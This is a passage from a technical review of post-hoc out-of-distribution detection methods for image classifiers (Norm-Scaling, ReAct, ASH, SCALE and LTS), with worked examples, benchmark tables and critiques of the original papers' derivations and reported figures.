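Let μ_j be the mean of class j's logit over the training images, and σ_j its standard deviation. Norm-Scaling replaces each logit z_j with

z′_j = (z_j − μ_j) / σ_j.

Both statistics cover all the training images, not only those of class j. With CIFAR-10, nine-tenths of the values used to compute μ_j come from images of other classes. The network needs no special training, but computing the statistics requires the training images, or at least their logits.

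Suppose half the training images belong to class A and have logits (8, 2), and half belong to class B and have logits (4, 6). The class A logit then has mean 6 and the class B logit has mean 4, both with standard deviation 2. An OOD image has logits (7, 4).

| Image | Logits | Softmax confidence | Normalised logits | Softmax confidence after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, class A | (8, 2) | 0.998 | (1, −1) | 0.881 |
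| ID, class B | (4, 6) | 0.881 | (−1, 1) | 0.881 |
| OOD | (7, 4) | 0.953 | (0.5, 0) | 0.622 |

Before normalisation, any threshold low enough to accept the class B image also accepts the OOD image. After normalisation, a threshold of 0.7 accepts both ID images and rejects the OOD image. The OOD image scored high only because this network tends to give class A higher logits, and subtracting the means removes that tendency.

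Normalising each class separately can also change the predicted class. The original network assigns an image with logits (6, 5) to class A, but the normalised logits, (0, 0.5), favour class B. This can happen because Norm-Scaling's constants differ between classes, though they do not depend on the image's features. A scaling factor computed per image, as in SCALE, cannot reorder an image's logits (ignoring bias terms), but it also cannot correct a bias towards one class. As with feature scaling, taking the label from the original logits keeps the prediction unchanged.

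At test time, Ravikumar and Roy start with the constants computed from the training set and update them with the logits of every test image, whether ID or OOD. The update formulas seem to contain a mistake. They add the new value to the old mean and divide by t + 1, where t is the number of test images so far, without first multiplying the old mean by t. Followed literally, they would shrink the mean towards zero even if every image had the same logits. An ordinary running average with that divisor would count the whole training set as a single observation, so after a few hundred images the statistics would come almost entirely from the test data.

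### Results on four training sets

Ravikumar and Roy trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and TinyImageNet, with five random seeds for each. They tested each network on seven OOD datasets: Gaussian noise, uniform noise and five sets of real images. For the CIFAR networks, the real images came from SVHN, Textures, LSUN, TinyImageNet and Places365. They did not test networks trained on one CIFAR dataset on the other.

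The paper compares Norm-Scaling with softmax confidence, energy and two older detectors, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. ODIN combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input image. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class mean, allowing for the spread of the features. The table gives the average AUROC over the seven OOD datasets.

| ID data | Softmax confidence | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Energy | Norm-Scaling |
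|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.3% | 89.7% | 85.3% | 88.0% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.5% | 73.1% | 65.3% | 67.2% | 89.3% |
| SVHN | 92.4% | 83.6% | 93.9% | 91.4% | 91.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 55.1% | 64.2% | 78.2% | 55.3% | 79.4% |
| Average | 74.1% | 77.6% | 80.7% | 75.5% | 88.6% |

According to the abstract, Norm-Scaling improves on earlier methods by 9.78% in AUROC and 5.99% in AUPR, and reduces FPR95 by 33.19%. AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. If OOD is the positive group, recall is the share of OOD images that the detector rejects, and precision is the share of rejected images that are OOD.

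The first two figures are relative gains over the Mahalanobis averages. AUROC rose from 80.7% to 88.6% (7.9 points) and AUPR from 77.2% to 81.8% (4.6 points). The third figure, 33.19%, does not follow from the averages. Average FPR95 fell from 46.9% with Mahalanobis to a printed 35.8% with Norm-Scaling, a relative reduction of 23.7%. The 33.19% matches a comparison of that 35.8% with the Mahalanobis result for TinyImageNet alone (53.6%), which is in the row above the average. The printed 35.8% also looks wrong, since the four results behind it average 34.7%.

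Ravikumar and Roy report that Norm-Scaling raises AUROC by 23% and AUPR by 24% over plain softmax confidence, and reduces FPR95 by 31%. These figures are averages of the relative changes on the four training sets. In absolute terms, the average AUROC rose by 14.5 points.

AUPR depends on how many images each dataset contains. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Norm-Scaling had similar AUROCs on LSUN and Places365 (93.1% and 91.6%), but its AUPRs were 78.2% and 97.0%. The test used 3,000 images from LSUN and 36,500 from Places365, and high precision is easier to achieve when most test images are OOD. The higher AUPR on Places365 also implies that OOD is the positive group. If so, the FPR95 figures are probably the reversed version, which counts rejected ID images.

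Noise images account for much of the improvement. On CIFAR-100 networks, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 26.0% against Gaussian noise, so it was usually higher for noise than for real CIFAR-100 images. Norm-Scaling had an AUROC of 100.0%. Without the two noise datasets, its average AUROC gain over softmax confidence falls from 14.5 points to 7.9.

| ID data | Gain over softmax confidence, all seven OOD sets | Gain over softmax confidence, five sets of real images | Gain over energy, five sets of real images |
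|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +11.6 | +8.2 | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | +22.9 | +13.1 | +10.2 |
| SVHN | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| TinyImageNet | +24.3 | +11.2 | +11.2 |

The remaining gains are large on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but much of the improvement comes from tests against SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. On the CIFAR-100 networks, AUROC against SVHN rose from 74.3% to 97.0%. Against TinyImageNet, the only near-OOD test for the CIFAR networks, Norm-Scaling scored 78.8%, compared with 73.8% for softmax confidence and 78.6% for energy. The CIFAR-10 networks scored 89.2%, 83.4% and 89.0%, in the same order. So on near-OOD images, switching from softmax confidence to energy gave nearly all of the improvement.

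When SVHN was the training set, softmax confidence had a slightly higher AUROC than Norm-Scaling and a lower FPR95 (26.6% against 34.0%). Ravikumar and Roy attribute the AUROC result to the size of the SVHN test set, but AUROC does not depend on the relative sizes of the in-distribution and out-of-distribution test sets. Softmax confidence was already strong on SVHN, which left less room for improvement, but that alone wouldn't explain why Norm-Scaling did worse.

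The baselines were also fairly weak. The CIFAR-10 networks had a classification accuracy of 92.9% and the CIFAR-100 networks 71.6%, compared with 95.1% and 77.3% for the ResNet-18 networks of Zhang and colleagues. Liu and Qin list 88.9% for softmax confidence against TinyImageNet with their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, nearly the same as Norm-Scaling's 89.2%. Mahalanobis is also a poor representative of the state of the art on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues measured its AUROC at 58.7% on near-OOD and 69.4% on far-OOD data, well below the 80.3% and 77.8% of softmax confidence.

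### Where the gain might come from

If a single threshold treats the classes unequally, one possible fix is to give each class its own threshold. Ravikumar and Roy tested this by grouping the images by predicted class, computing the AUROC of softmax confidence within each group, and averaging the results. This raised AUROC from 82.3% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.5% to 75.4% on CIFAR-100. Norm-Scaling reached 93.9% and 89.3%, so they conclude that it is the better fix.

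But the result also counts against their explanation, because more than half of the gain seems to come from something other than making the classes comparable. The test is rough, since it gives each class equal weight however few OOD images fall into it and skips classes with none. The AUPR figures for separate thresholds can't be compared with the other columns, because they appear to treat ID as the positive group while the others treat OOD as positive.

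Ravikumar and Roy also interpret Norm-Scaling as temperature scaling without a temperature to choose. Suppose a ten-class network gives each class a logit of 20 on its own images and 0 on all others. Softmax confidence is then about 0.99999998. Over a balanced training set, each logit has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 6, so normalising turns 20 into 3 and 0 into −0.33, which lowers the confidence to 0.76. Because every class has the same mean and standard deviation here, normalising has exactly the same effect as a temperature of 6.

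To support this interpretation, they measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. When they added an adjustable temperature to Norm-Scaling, the error was lowest at temperatures near 1 on CIFAR-10, SVHN and TinyImageNet. With ordinary temperature scaling, the best temperature varied by orders of magnitude. This is decent evidence that Norm-Scaling sets a sensible temperature, but a sensible temperature does little for detection. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, temperature scaling improved on softmax confidence by less than one point of AUROC on both CIFAR benchmarks, for both near-OOD and far-OOD data.

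The running statistics may well explain the results on noise. The noise sets were as large as the ID test set, so half of the test images were noise. Suppose every noise image has a logit of 10 for some class and ID images average 4. The running mean settles near 7, so noise images are 3 above it. The standard deviation is at least 3, so their normalised logit is at most 1. By the same argument, a noise image's normalised logit for every class lies between −1 and 1. With 100 classes, its softmax confidence then cannot exceed about 7%. An ID image can score much higher, because only one test image in 200 belongs to its class, so its top logit can lie many standard deviations above the mean.

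This argument assumes that the network responds to all noise images in nearly the same way, and that the software used ordinary running averages. If it is right, the method performs well partly because the test contains so many OOD images. With one noise image in a hundred, the limit on a normalised logit would be about 10 instead of 1, which would barely constrain it. The scores, and therefore AUROC, would then depend on how common OOD images are. Ravikumar and Roy shuffled the ID and OOD images together, which keeps their order from affecting the results, but not their proportion. They report no test with the statistics frozen at their training values. Such a test would show how much the test data contributed.

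### Related normalisations and later comparisons

A slightly older method provides better evidence for the per-class idea. *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) looks for unexpected objects on roads with a network that assigns a class to every pixel. The network chooses the class first, and the method then standardises only the winning logit, using the mean and standard deviation of winning logits among training pixels with the same predicted class. Standardising therefore cannot change the label, and the statistics describe the winning logits, whose distributions differ between classes.

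Jung and colleagues take these statistics from the training data and keep them fixed. On a validation set of real road obstacles, standardisation alone raised the AUROC of the max logit from 92.0% to 96.5% and cut FPR95 from 38.1% to 15.5%. The whole gain came from making the classes comparable. Street scenes have very uneven classes, with far more pixels of road than of trains, so the gain could be smaller on CIFAR-10, where every class has the same number of images.

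*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) standardises logits by rank instead of class. It computes one mean and standard deviation from the largest logits of all training images, another pair from the second largest, and so on. This puts the ranks on a common scale so that a score can combine them, but it does not correct differences between classes.

The Norm-Scaling results are best treated as being of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues did not include the method among the roughly 40 they ran for OpenOOD v1.5, and Kim and colleagues left it out of their 2026 comparison. It is also missing from the CIFAR-10 benchmark script of pytorch-ood, a public library of OOD detectors.

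## SCALE: multiplying all features of an image by one factor

SCALE multiplies every feature of an image by the same number and uses the energy score of the resulting logits to detect OOD images. The multiplier depends on how evenly the image's activity spreads over its features. Xu and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2024, and several later methods build on it.

Two earlier methods that improved detection, ReAct and ASH, led to SCALE. ReAct caps the largest features, while ASH deletes the small features and, in its best-known version, enlarges the large ones. SCALE came out of an attempt to explain why ASH works.

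### ReAct: clipping the largest features

In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) compared the penultimate features of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on ID images and on OOD images from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. For the ID images, the average activation was nearly the same for every feature. For the OOD images, the averages varied much more across features, and a few were very high. Those few features can produce a large logit on their own, which makes the network overconfident.

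ReAct replaces every feature that exceeds a ceiling c with c. Sun and colleagues usually set c at the 90th percentile of ID features, so the method needs some ID images and applies the same ceiling to every test image. With iNaturalist as the OOD data, clipping cut the FPR@95 of the energy score from 55.7% to 20.4%. It also lowered classification accuracy on ImageNet from 75.1% to 73.8% when the classifier used the clipped features.

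Sun and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation causes the outsized features, because its statistics fit only the training data. When they recomputed the statistics on a batch of iNaturalist images, the outsized features disappeared and AUROC rose to 99.6%, compared with 90.0% for plain energy and 96.2% for ReAct. This result is good evidence about the cause, but the method isn't a usable detector because it requires a batch of images already known to be OOD. Batch normalisation can't be the whole cause, because networks with group or weight normalisation, which store no such statistics, also had more erratic features on OOD images.

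The gains on CIFAR were smaller. With a ResNet-18 on the six-dataset suite, clipping raised the average AUROC of energy from 93.6% to 94.3% for CIFAR-10 and from 82.8% to 87.5% for CIFAR-100. It also raised the average AUROC of softmax confidence from 91.2% to 91.7% for CIFAR-10 and from 76.8% to 80.4% for CIFAR-100.

### ASH: deleting the small features

ASH, short for activation shaping, comes from Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It finds the p-th percentile of an image's own features and sets every feature below it to zero. What happens to the surviving features depends on the variant:

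- ASH-P leaves them as they are.
- ASH-B sets them all to the same value, the sum of the original features divided by the number of survivors.
- ASH-S multiplies them by exp(r), where r is the sum of the features before pruning divided by the sum after pruning.

ASH-S worked best on CIFAR-10 with p = 0.95, which prunes all but about 17 of the 342 features in the DenseNet-101 that Djurisic and colleagues used. They also tried replacing the remaining features with random numbers between 0 and 10. On ImageNet, this random replacement still gave an average AUROC of up to 90.8%, compared with 86.2% for plain energy.

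Djurisic and colleagues had no firm explanation and openly called for one in their appendix. They conjectured that large networks produce far more features than they need, so removing most of them cleans up the representation. Redundancy could explain why the classifier still works after pruning, but it doesn't explain why OOD images become easier to detect.

### SCALE: keeping every feature

ASH-S prunes and scales at once, so Xu and colleagues tested the two steps separately on ImageNet. As p rose to 0.85, AUROC increased with scaling alone and decreased with pruning alone. ASH-S lay between them. They therefore kept the factor and dropped the pruning:

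1. Add up all the features of the image to get Q.
2. Add up only the features above the image's own p-th percentile to get Q_p.
3. Compute r = Q/Q_p.
4. Multiply every feature by exp(r).
5. Pass the scaled features through the final layer, giving the logits z′ = W(exp(r) h) + b, and compute the energy score of z′.

SCALE uses the percentile only to compute r. Suppose p = 0.8 and two images have ten features each. Image A has features (4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0). These sum to 20 and the top two sum to 8, so r = 20/8 = 2.5 and the factor is exp(2.5) = 12.2. Image B has features (8, 6, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). These also sum to 20, but the top two sum to 14, so r = 20/14 = 1.43 and the factor is exp(1.43) = 4.2.

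| Method | Features of image A | Features of image B |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0) | (8, 6, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
| ReAct, ceiling of 5 | (4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0) | (5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
| ASH-P | (4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (8, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| ASH-B | (10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| ASH-S | (48.7, 48.7, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (33.4, 25.0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
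| SCALE | (48.7, 48.7, 36.5, 36.5, 24.4, 24.4, 12.2, 12.2, 0, 0) | (33.4, 25.0, 4.2, 4.2, 4.2, 4.2, 4.2, 4.2, 0, 0) |

The example also suggests how ReAct and ASH-S can both work despite treating large features differently. Image B has the few outsized features that Sun and colleagues associate with OOD images. ReAct reduces B's total from 20 to 16 and leaves A's at 20. Pruning alone favours B, leaving it with a total of 14 and A with 8. But the factor in ASH-S reverses the order, raising the totals to about 58 for B and 97 for A. ASH-S, like ReAct, therefore penalises an image whose activity is concentrated in a few large features. SCALE applies the same penalty without removing any features.

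### What the ratio measures

The ratio r depends on the relative sizes of the features, not on their overall scale. If every feature doubles, the same features stay above the percentile and both Q and Q_p double, so r does not change. If no feature is negative, r is the L1 norm of h (Q) divided by the L1 norm of its pruned version (Q_p). Kim and colleagues also interpret r as a measure of how activity is distributed across features, which is low when the activity is concentrated in a few large features and high when it is spread across many.

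For non-negative features, r lies between 1 and 1/(1 − p). It is at least 1 because Q_p cannot be larger than Q, and it equals 1 when the features above the threshold account for all the activity. Those features make up a share 1 − p of the total number, and their average cannot be lower than the average of all features, so Q_p is at least (1 − p)Q, which gives the upper limit. (If several features tie at the threshold, this assumes that exactly a share 1 − p counts as being above it.) With p = 0.8, r lies between 1 and 5, and the factor exp(r) lies between about 2.7 and 148. Neither limit holds for networks with negative features, such as many vision transformers.

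Images A and B have equal L1 norms, but A has an L2 norm of 7.7 and B has one of 10.3. A detector that used the L2 norm as its score would therefore rate B as more likely to be ID, whereas SCALE gives A the larger factor.

The final score still depends on the size of the features because the logits do. As Kim and colleagues showed, the energy after scaling is almost entirely the max logit. If the bias is negligible, the score is then roughly exp(r) times the original max logit, and SCALE ranks images by

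r + log(max logit).

Image A's r is 1.07 higher than B's, so B would need a max logit about 2.9 times as large as A's to reach the same score. *AdaSCALE* (2025) describes such methods as combining two signals, the activation pattern and the original logits, and argues that one can compensate when the other falls short. But if r tends to be larger for OOD images in some network, it can spoil a ranking that was correct using the logits alone.

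The exponential determines how much weight r has relative to the logits. Djurisic and colleagues compared ASH-S with a version that multiplied the surviving features by r itself. On ImageNet, the average FPR@95 was 36.7% with r and 22.8% with exp(r). In the worked example, using r would reduce A's advantage over B from a factor of 2.9 to 1.75. The theory behind SCALE does not specifically favor the exponential, so the main reason to use it is that it worked better in this test.

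It also matters that the percentile is computed separately for each image. Djurisic and colleagues tried ASH-S with a single threshold computed from the training data, and at p = 0.9 its average AUROC on ImageNet fell from 95.1% to 87.8%. A likely explanation is that r is no longer scale-invariant when the threshold is fixed. Lengthening a feature vector then pushes more features above the threshold, so Q_p becomes a larger share of Q and r falls. If ID images have longer feature vectors, as norm-based detectors assume, the fixed threshold tends to give them smaller factors.

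### Why ID images might have a larger ratio

Xu and colleagues explain the method with a statistical model in which each feature is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then passed through a ReLU. The resulting distribution is called a rectified Gaussian. The model uses one μ and σ for all features of ID images and a separate pair for all features of OOD images.

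Because r doesn't depend on the overall size of the features, it depends on μ and σ only through their ratio. If μ is much larger than σ, all the features are nearly equal and r approaches its upper limit. If μ is well below zero, most features are zero and the few nonzero features account for all the activity, so r is close to 1. Xu and colleagues assume that μ/σ is higher for ID images, because a trained network should respond more strongly to familiar inputs. If so, r tends to be larger for ID images.

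To make this exact, let u = μ/σ. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, φ its density, and C the average of the top 1 − p share of its values. With many features and a percentile threshold above zero,

r ≈ (uΦ(u) + φ(u)) / ((1 − p)(u + C)).

The numerator is the average feature after the ReLU, and u + C is the average feature above the threshold, both in units of σ.

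The published proof leaves out the term φ(u), which is negligible only if u is fairly large. Xu and colleagues justify the omission by saying that σ is very small, but u is a ratio, so shrinking μ and σ together changes neither u nor r. With p = 0.85, the formula gives the following values.

| μ/σ | r | r without the dropped term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.71 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.26 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.20 |
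| 2 | 3.77 | 3.67 |

At μ = 0, the shortened formula gives a ratio of zero, which is impossible because r is at least 1. The proof then replaces 1/(1 + C/u) with 1 − C/u, which is also a poor approximation. For u = 1 and p = 0.85, the first expression is 0.39 and the second is −0.55.

The conclusion still holds despite these errors. With the missing term restored, the slope of r with respect to u has the same sign as CΦ(u) − φ(u). This is positive whenever the percentile threshold is above zero, that is, when fewer than a share p of the features are zero. If more of them are zero, then Q_p = Q and r = 1. So in this model a higher μ/σ never lowers r, and deriving this requires neither approximation.

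The exact formula doesn't support the paper's explanation of how to choose p. In Xu and colleagues' near-OOD tests on ImageNet, AUROC rose from 79.3% at p = 0.65 to 81.4% at p = 0.85, then fell to 73.4% at p = 0.95. They link the fall to C, which they say decreases once p passes about 0.95, but by their definition C keeps rising, from 1.55 at p = 0.85 to 2.06 at 0.95 and 2.67 at 0.99.

They also suggest, more plausibly, that r becomes unreliable when it depends on too few features. At p = 0.95, only about 102 of the ResNet-50's 2,048 features are above the threshold. A higher p also gives r more influence relative to the logits. Under the model, an image with μ/σ = 1 gets a factor 1.25 times that of an image with μ/σ = 0.5 when p = 0.65. The ratio rises to 1.8 at p = 0.85 and 5.1 at p = 0.95. At high values of p, errors in r could therefore easily outweigh the information in the logits.

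### How well the assumptions hold

The evidence that features follow a rectified Gaussian is weak. Xu and colleagues ran a chi-square test on the features of each image, and the average p-values ranged from 0.083 for iNaturalist to 0.296 for ImageNet. They take averages above 0.05 as verification, but failing to reject a distribution is not strong evidence for it. If the features did follow a rectified Gaussian, the p-values would average about 0.5.

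Another problem with the model is that a ResNet averages each channel grid after its last ReLU, so the features that enter the final layer should have fewer exact zeros than the model predicts. The features also don't all share one mean. To model OOD images, Sun and colleagues needed a different mean for each feature and a long upper tail.

Xu and colleagues also assume that ID and OOD features have equal variances, but Sun and colleagues found that OOD features vary more. This barely weakens the argument, because only μ/σ matters, and a larger σ lowers that ratio for OOD images as long as μ is positive.

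SCALE depends on μ/σ being higher for ID images than for OOD images. Xu and colleagues measured this ratio on ImageNet and found that the condition held for all the OOD datasets they tried. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) checked the condition in the four main OpenOOD set-ups, which use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet as ID data, and found that it failed in three. In those three, for most values of p, the largest features made up a smaller share of the total for OOD images than for ID images, which is the opposite of what SCALE needs.

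When the features of each image were sorted by size and the sorted lists averaged, the largest features of OOD images on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 were smaller than those of ID images, and the smallest were larger. The ImageNet ResNet-50 showed the opposite pattern. An OOD image with the CIFAR-10 pattern tends to have a larger r than an ID image, so SCALE amplifies its logits more.

Neural collapse may explain this. In the earlier example, the three collapsed classes have feature vectors (6, 0, 0), (0, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 6). If the weight vector of the first class is (2, −1, −1), in line with its centred mean, an ID image of that class has a logit of 12. An OOD image with features (3, 2, 1), which activates all three classes to some degree, has a logit of 3. If only the top feature counts as above the threshold, r is 1 for the ID image and 2 for the OOD image. After scaling, the logits are 32.6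 and 22.2. The ID image still scores higher, but only by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 4, and a less typical ID image could easily score lower than the OOD image.

The condition is still a poor guide to whether SCALE helps in practice. In Guglielmo and Masana's runs, SCALE had a higher average AUROC than energy in three of the four set-ups, so it must have helped in at least two where the condition failed. They used the best value of p for each set-up, and their measurements allow r to favour ID images at some percentiles even when it doesn't at most percentiles. In the rectified-Gaussian model, p couldn't change whether r favours ID images, which is further evidence that the model is too simple.

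### When the predicted class stays the same

Scaling can change classification accuracy when the bias is non-zero, although Xu and colleagues present unchanged accuracy as a guaranteed advantage over ASH. The scaled logits rank the classes the same way as Wh + b/exp(r), so a factor of 12.2 reduces the influence of the bias to about a twelfth.

The prediction is certain to stay the same if the biases are zero, if they are equal for all classes, or if the method also multiplies them by exp(r), which is the same as scaling the logits.

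In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the issue made no visible difference. With SCALE, the DenseNet-101 networks kept their accuracy of 94.53% on CIFAR-10 and 75.04% on CIFAR-100, while ASH-S lowered them to 94.02% and 71.65%. The CIFAR-100 loss is substantial for a system that uses the shaped features for both detection and classification, so avoiding it is a practical advantage of SCALE even if the guarantee isn't exact.

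### Results on the six-dataset CIFAR suite

The original CIFAR experiments use DenseNet-101 networks and average the results over the six OOD datasets. The table combines Xu and colleagues' results with results for the ASH variants from Djurisic and colleagues, who used the same set-up. Each cell lists AUROC, then FPR@95.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 92.46% / 48.73% | 74.36% / 80.13% |
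| Energy | 94.57% / 26.55% | 81.19% / 68.45% |
| ASH-P | 95.22% / 23.45% | 82.71% / 64.53% |
| ASH-B | 96.02% / 20.23% | 88.04% / 48.73% |
| ASH-S | 96.61% / 15.05% | 90.02% / 41.40% |
| SCALE | 97.27% / 12.57% | 90.74% / 38.99% |

SCALE is far better than softmax confidence on both datasets, but part of that improvement comes from using the energy score, which requires no scaling.

| ID data | Measure | Change from softmax confidence to energy | Change from energy to SCALE |
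|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR@95 | −22.18 points | −13.98 points |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | +2.11 points | +2.70 points |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR@95 | −11.68 points | −29.46 points |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | +6.83 points | +9.55 points |

Energy alone accounts for about three-fifths of the reduction in FPR@95 on CIFAR-10, while scaling accounts for most of the reduction on CIFAR-100. Scaling contributes a little more than half of the gain in AUROC on both datasets. Comparing SCALE only with softmax confidence therefore makes scaling look roughly twice as effective as it is, at least by AUROC.

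The two gains may not be independent, because activation shaping seems to need a score like energy. When Djurisic and colleagues combined ASH with softmax confidence, AUROC rose by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 (with ASH-P) and 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 (with ASH-B). They did not report ASH-S with softmax confidence on these datasets, but its large factors would probably saturate the softmax.

### Whether pruning does harm

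According to the published abstract, the benefits of ASH come only from scaling, and pruning is detrimental. The CIFAR results support the narrower claim that pruning small features hurts when the features are also scaled, since SCALE beats ASH-S on average. But ASH-P, which only prunes, beats plain energy on both CIFAR datasets and on an ImageNet ResNet-50, where its average AUROC is 89.0% compared with 86.2%.

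Xu and colleagues' theoretical case against pruning also has a gap. Pruning removes a share 1 − 1/r of the feature total, which is 60% for image A and 30% for image B. If r is larger for ID images, they lose a larger share of their activity, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the energy scores of ID images also fall more. This conclusion relies on a result from Sun and colleagues, who assume that the weights of each class sum to a positive number. They say this involves no loss of generality, because adding a constant to every weight does not change the softmax probabilities. However, it also adds a multiple of Q to every logit, which changes the energy score.

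Small features can also count for or against a class, so deleting many of them may remove a large share of the feature total while barely changing the top logit, or may even raise that logit. The argument for scaling avoids this problem because multiplying all the features by exp(r) multiplies each class's logit, apart from the bias, by the same factor.

### Differences between the OOD datasets

The averages hide large differences between the six OOD datasets. The table gives FPR@95 on each.

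| OOD data | CIFAR-10: softmax confidence | CIFAR-10: energy | CIFAR-10: SCALE | CIFAR-100: softmax confidence | CIFAR-100: energy | CIFAR-100: SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 47.24% | 40.61% | 5.80% | 81.70% | 87.46% | 22.05% |
| LSUN-Crop | 33.57% | 3.81% | 0.73% | 60.49% | 14.72% | 4.48% |
| LSUN-Resize | 42.10% | 9.28% | 3.36% | 85.24% | 70.65% | 46.02% |
| iSUN | 42.31% | 10.07% | 3.43% | 85.99% | 74.54% | 42.14% |
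| Textures | 64.15% | 56.12% | 23.42% | 84.79% | 84.15% | 34.20% |
| Places365 | 63.02% | 39.40% | 38.69% | 82.55% | 79.20% | 85.04% |

Scaling helps most on SVHN and Textures. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, energy has at most a marginally better FPR@95 than softmax confidence on these two datasets, while SCALE cuts FPR@95 by about 60 points on SVHN and 51 on Textures. Scaling helps less on LSUN-Crop, where energy alone already removes most false positives.

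Places365 is the exception. On the CIFAR-100 network, SCALE has an FPR@95 of 85.04% and an AUROC of 72.66%, both worse than the 82.55% and 74.31% of softmax confidence. Energy alone scores 79.20% and 77.72%, so scaling more than cancels its improvement over softmax confidence. ASH-S has an even lower AUROC of 71.62%. On the CIFAR-10 network, scaling raises AUROC on Places365 only from 91.64% to 91.74%.

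SCALE works well on LSUN and iSUN, which also show scenes, so scene content alone can't explain why it does worse on Places365. One possibility is that busy, natural-looking photographs activate many features moderately, which would give them a large r. Yu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the poor results of their norm-based score on Places365, but these experiments do not test it.

The ICLR version of the paper omits both LSUN datasets, so its CIFAR averages differ from the preprint's even though the results on the other four datasets are the same.

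| Method | CIFAR-10, four datasets (FPR@95 / AUROC) | CIFAR-100, four datasets (FPR@95 / AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 54.18% / 91.18% | 83.76% / 72.84% |
| Energy | 36.55% / 92.53% | 81.34% / 77.39% |
| SCALE | 17.84% / 96.16% | 45.86% / 88.44% |

On these four datasets, switching to energy lowers the FPR@95 for CIFAR-100 by only 2.4 points, and scaling lowers it by another 35.5. Most of energy's apparent benefit in the six-dataset average came from LSUN-Crop. The measured benefit of each step therefore depends heavily on which OOD images are in the test.

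### Near-OOD evidence and a training version

None of these CIFAR results cover near-OOD data, but Xu and colleagues tested near-OOD detection on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 and the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 76.0%, energy 75.9% and SCALE 81.4%, so the whole gain over softmax confidence came from scaling. On far-OOD data, the figures were 85.2%, 89.5% and 96.5%, respectively.

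They also used the factor in training, in a method called intermediate tensor shaping (ISH). ISH is not post-hoc, since it fine-tunes a trained network for ten epochs, giving images with a larger r more influence on the weights of the final layer. With SCALE as the detector, ISH raised near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 81.4% to 84.0%. Ten extra epochs of training without ISH reached 82.7%, so about half of the improvement came from training for longer. The remaining gain is some evidence that r is informative about how typical an ID image is.

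The early near-OOD evidence for CIFAR comes from Djurisic and colleagues, who tested ASH-S on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet-101 against CIFAR-100 images. ASH-S had a higher AUROC than both energy and softmax confidence, with a slight loss of accuracy. But on a different network, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 of OpenOOD v1.5, Kim and colleagues found that both ASH-S and SCALE did worse than softmax confidence against CIFAR-100.

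## LTS and AdaSCALE: scaling the logits and adapting the percentile

SCALE multiplies an image's features by exp(r), where r is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of the largest ones. It uses the same percentile for every image to decide which features count as the largest. A later method, LTS (logit scaling), multiplies the logits by r² instead. AdaSCALE, also later, gives each image its own percentile, based on how much the image's largest features change when a few pixels change.

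### LTS: multiplying the logits by the squared ratio

Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed LTS as a successor to ASH, which Djurisic and Liu had helped to develop. Djurisic and colleagues published it in the journal *Machine Vision and Applications* in 2025. The method has five steps:

1. Take the features after a ReLU and add them all up to get Q.
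2. Add up only the largest 5% to get Q_p.
3. Compute r = Q/Q_p and square it.
4. Multiply every logit by r².
5. Compute the energy score of the scaled logits.

The ReLU in the first step has no effect on ResNet or DenseNet features, which are already non-negative. In the LTS paper, p is the share of features treated as largest, so p = 5% there corresponds to p = 0.95 in SCALE.

For non-negative features, r is at least 1, so r² is positive. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number cannot change their order, because the factor multiplies the biases too. In the earlier two-class example, doubling the features changed the logits from (2.5, 2) to (3.5, 4) and reversed the prediction. Doubling the logits gives (5, 4), so the model still predicts the first class.

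LTS also takes the class label and its softmax probability from the original logits and uses the scaled logits only for detection, so neither the label nor the probability changes. Djurisic and colleagues present this as an advantage over SCALE, which they list among the methods that affect classification accuracy. SCALE can affect accuracy in principle, though Xu and colleagues measured no change on CIFAR.

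### Squaring compared with the exponential

| r | LTS factor, r² | SCALE factor, exp(r) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 9 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 148.4 |

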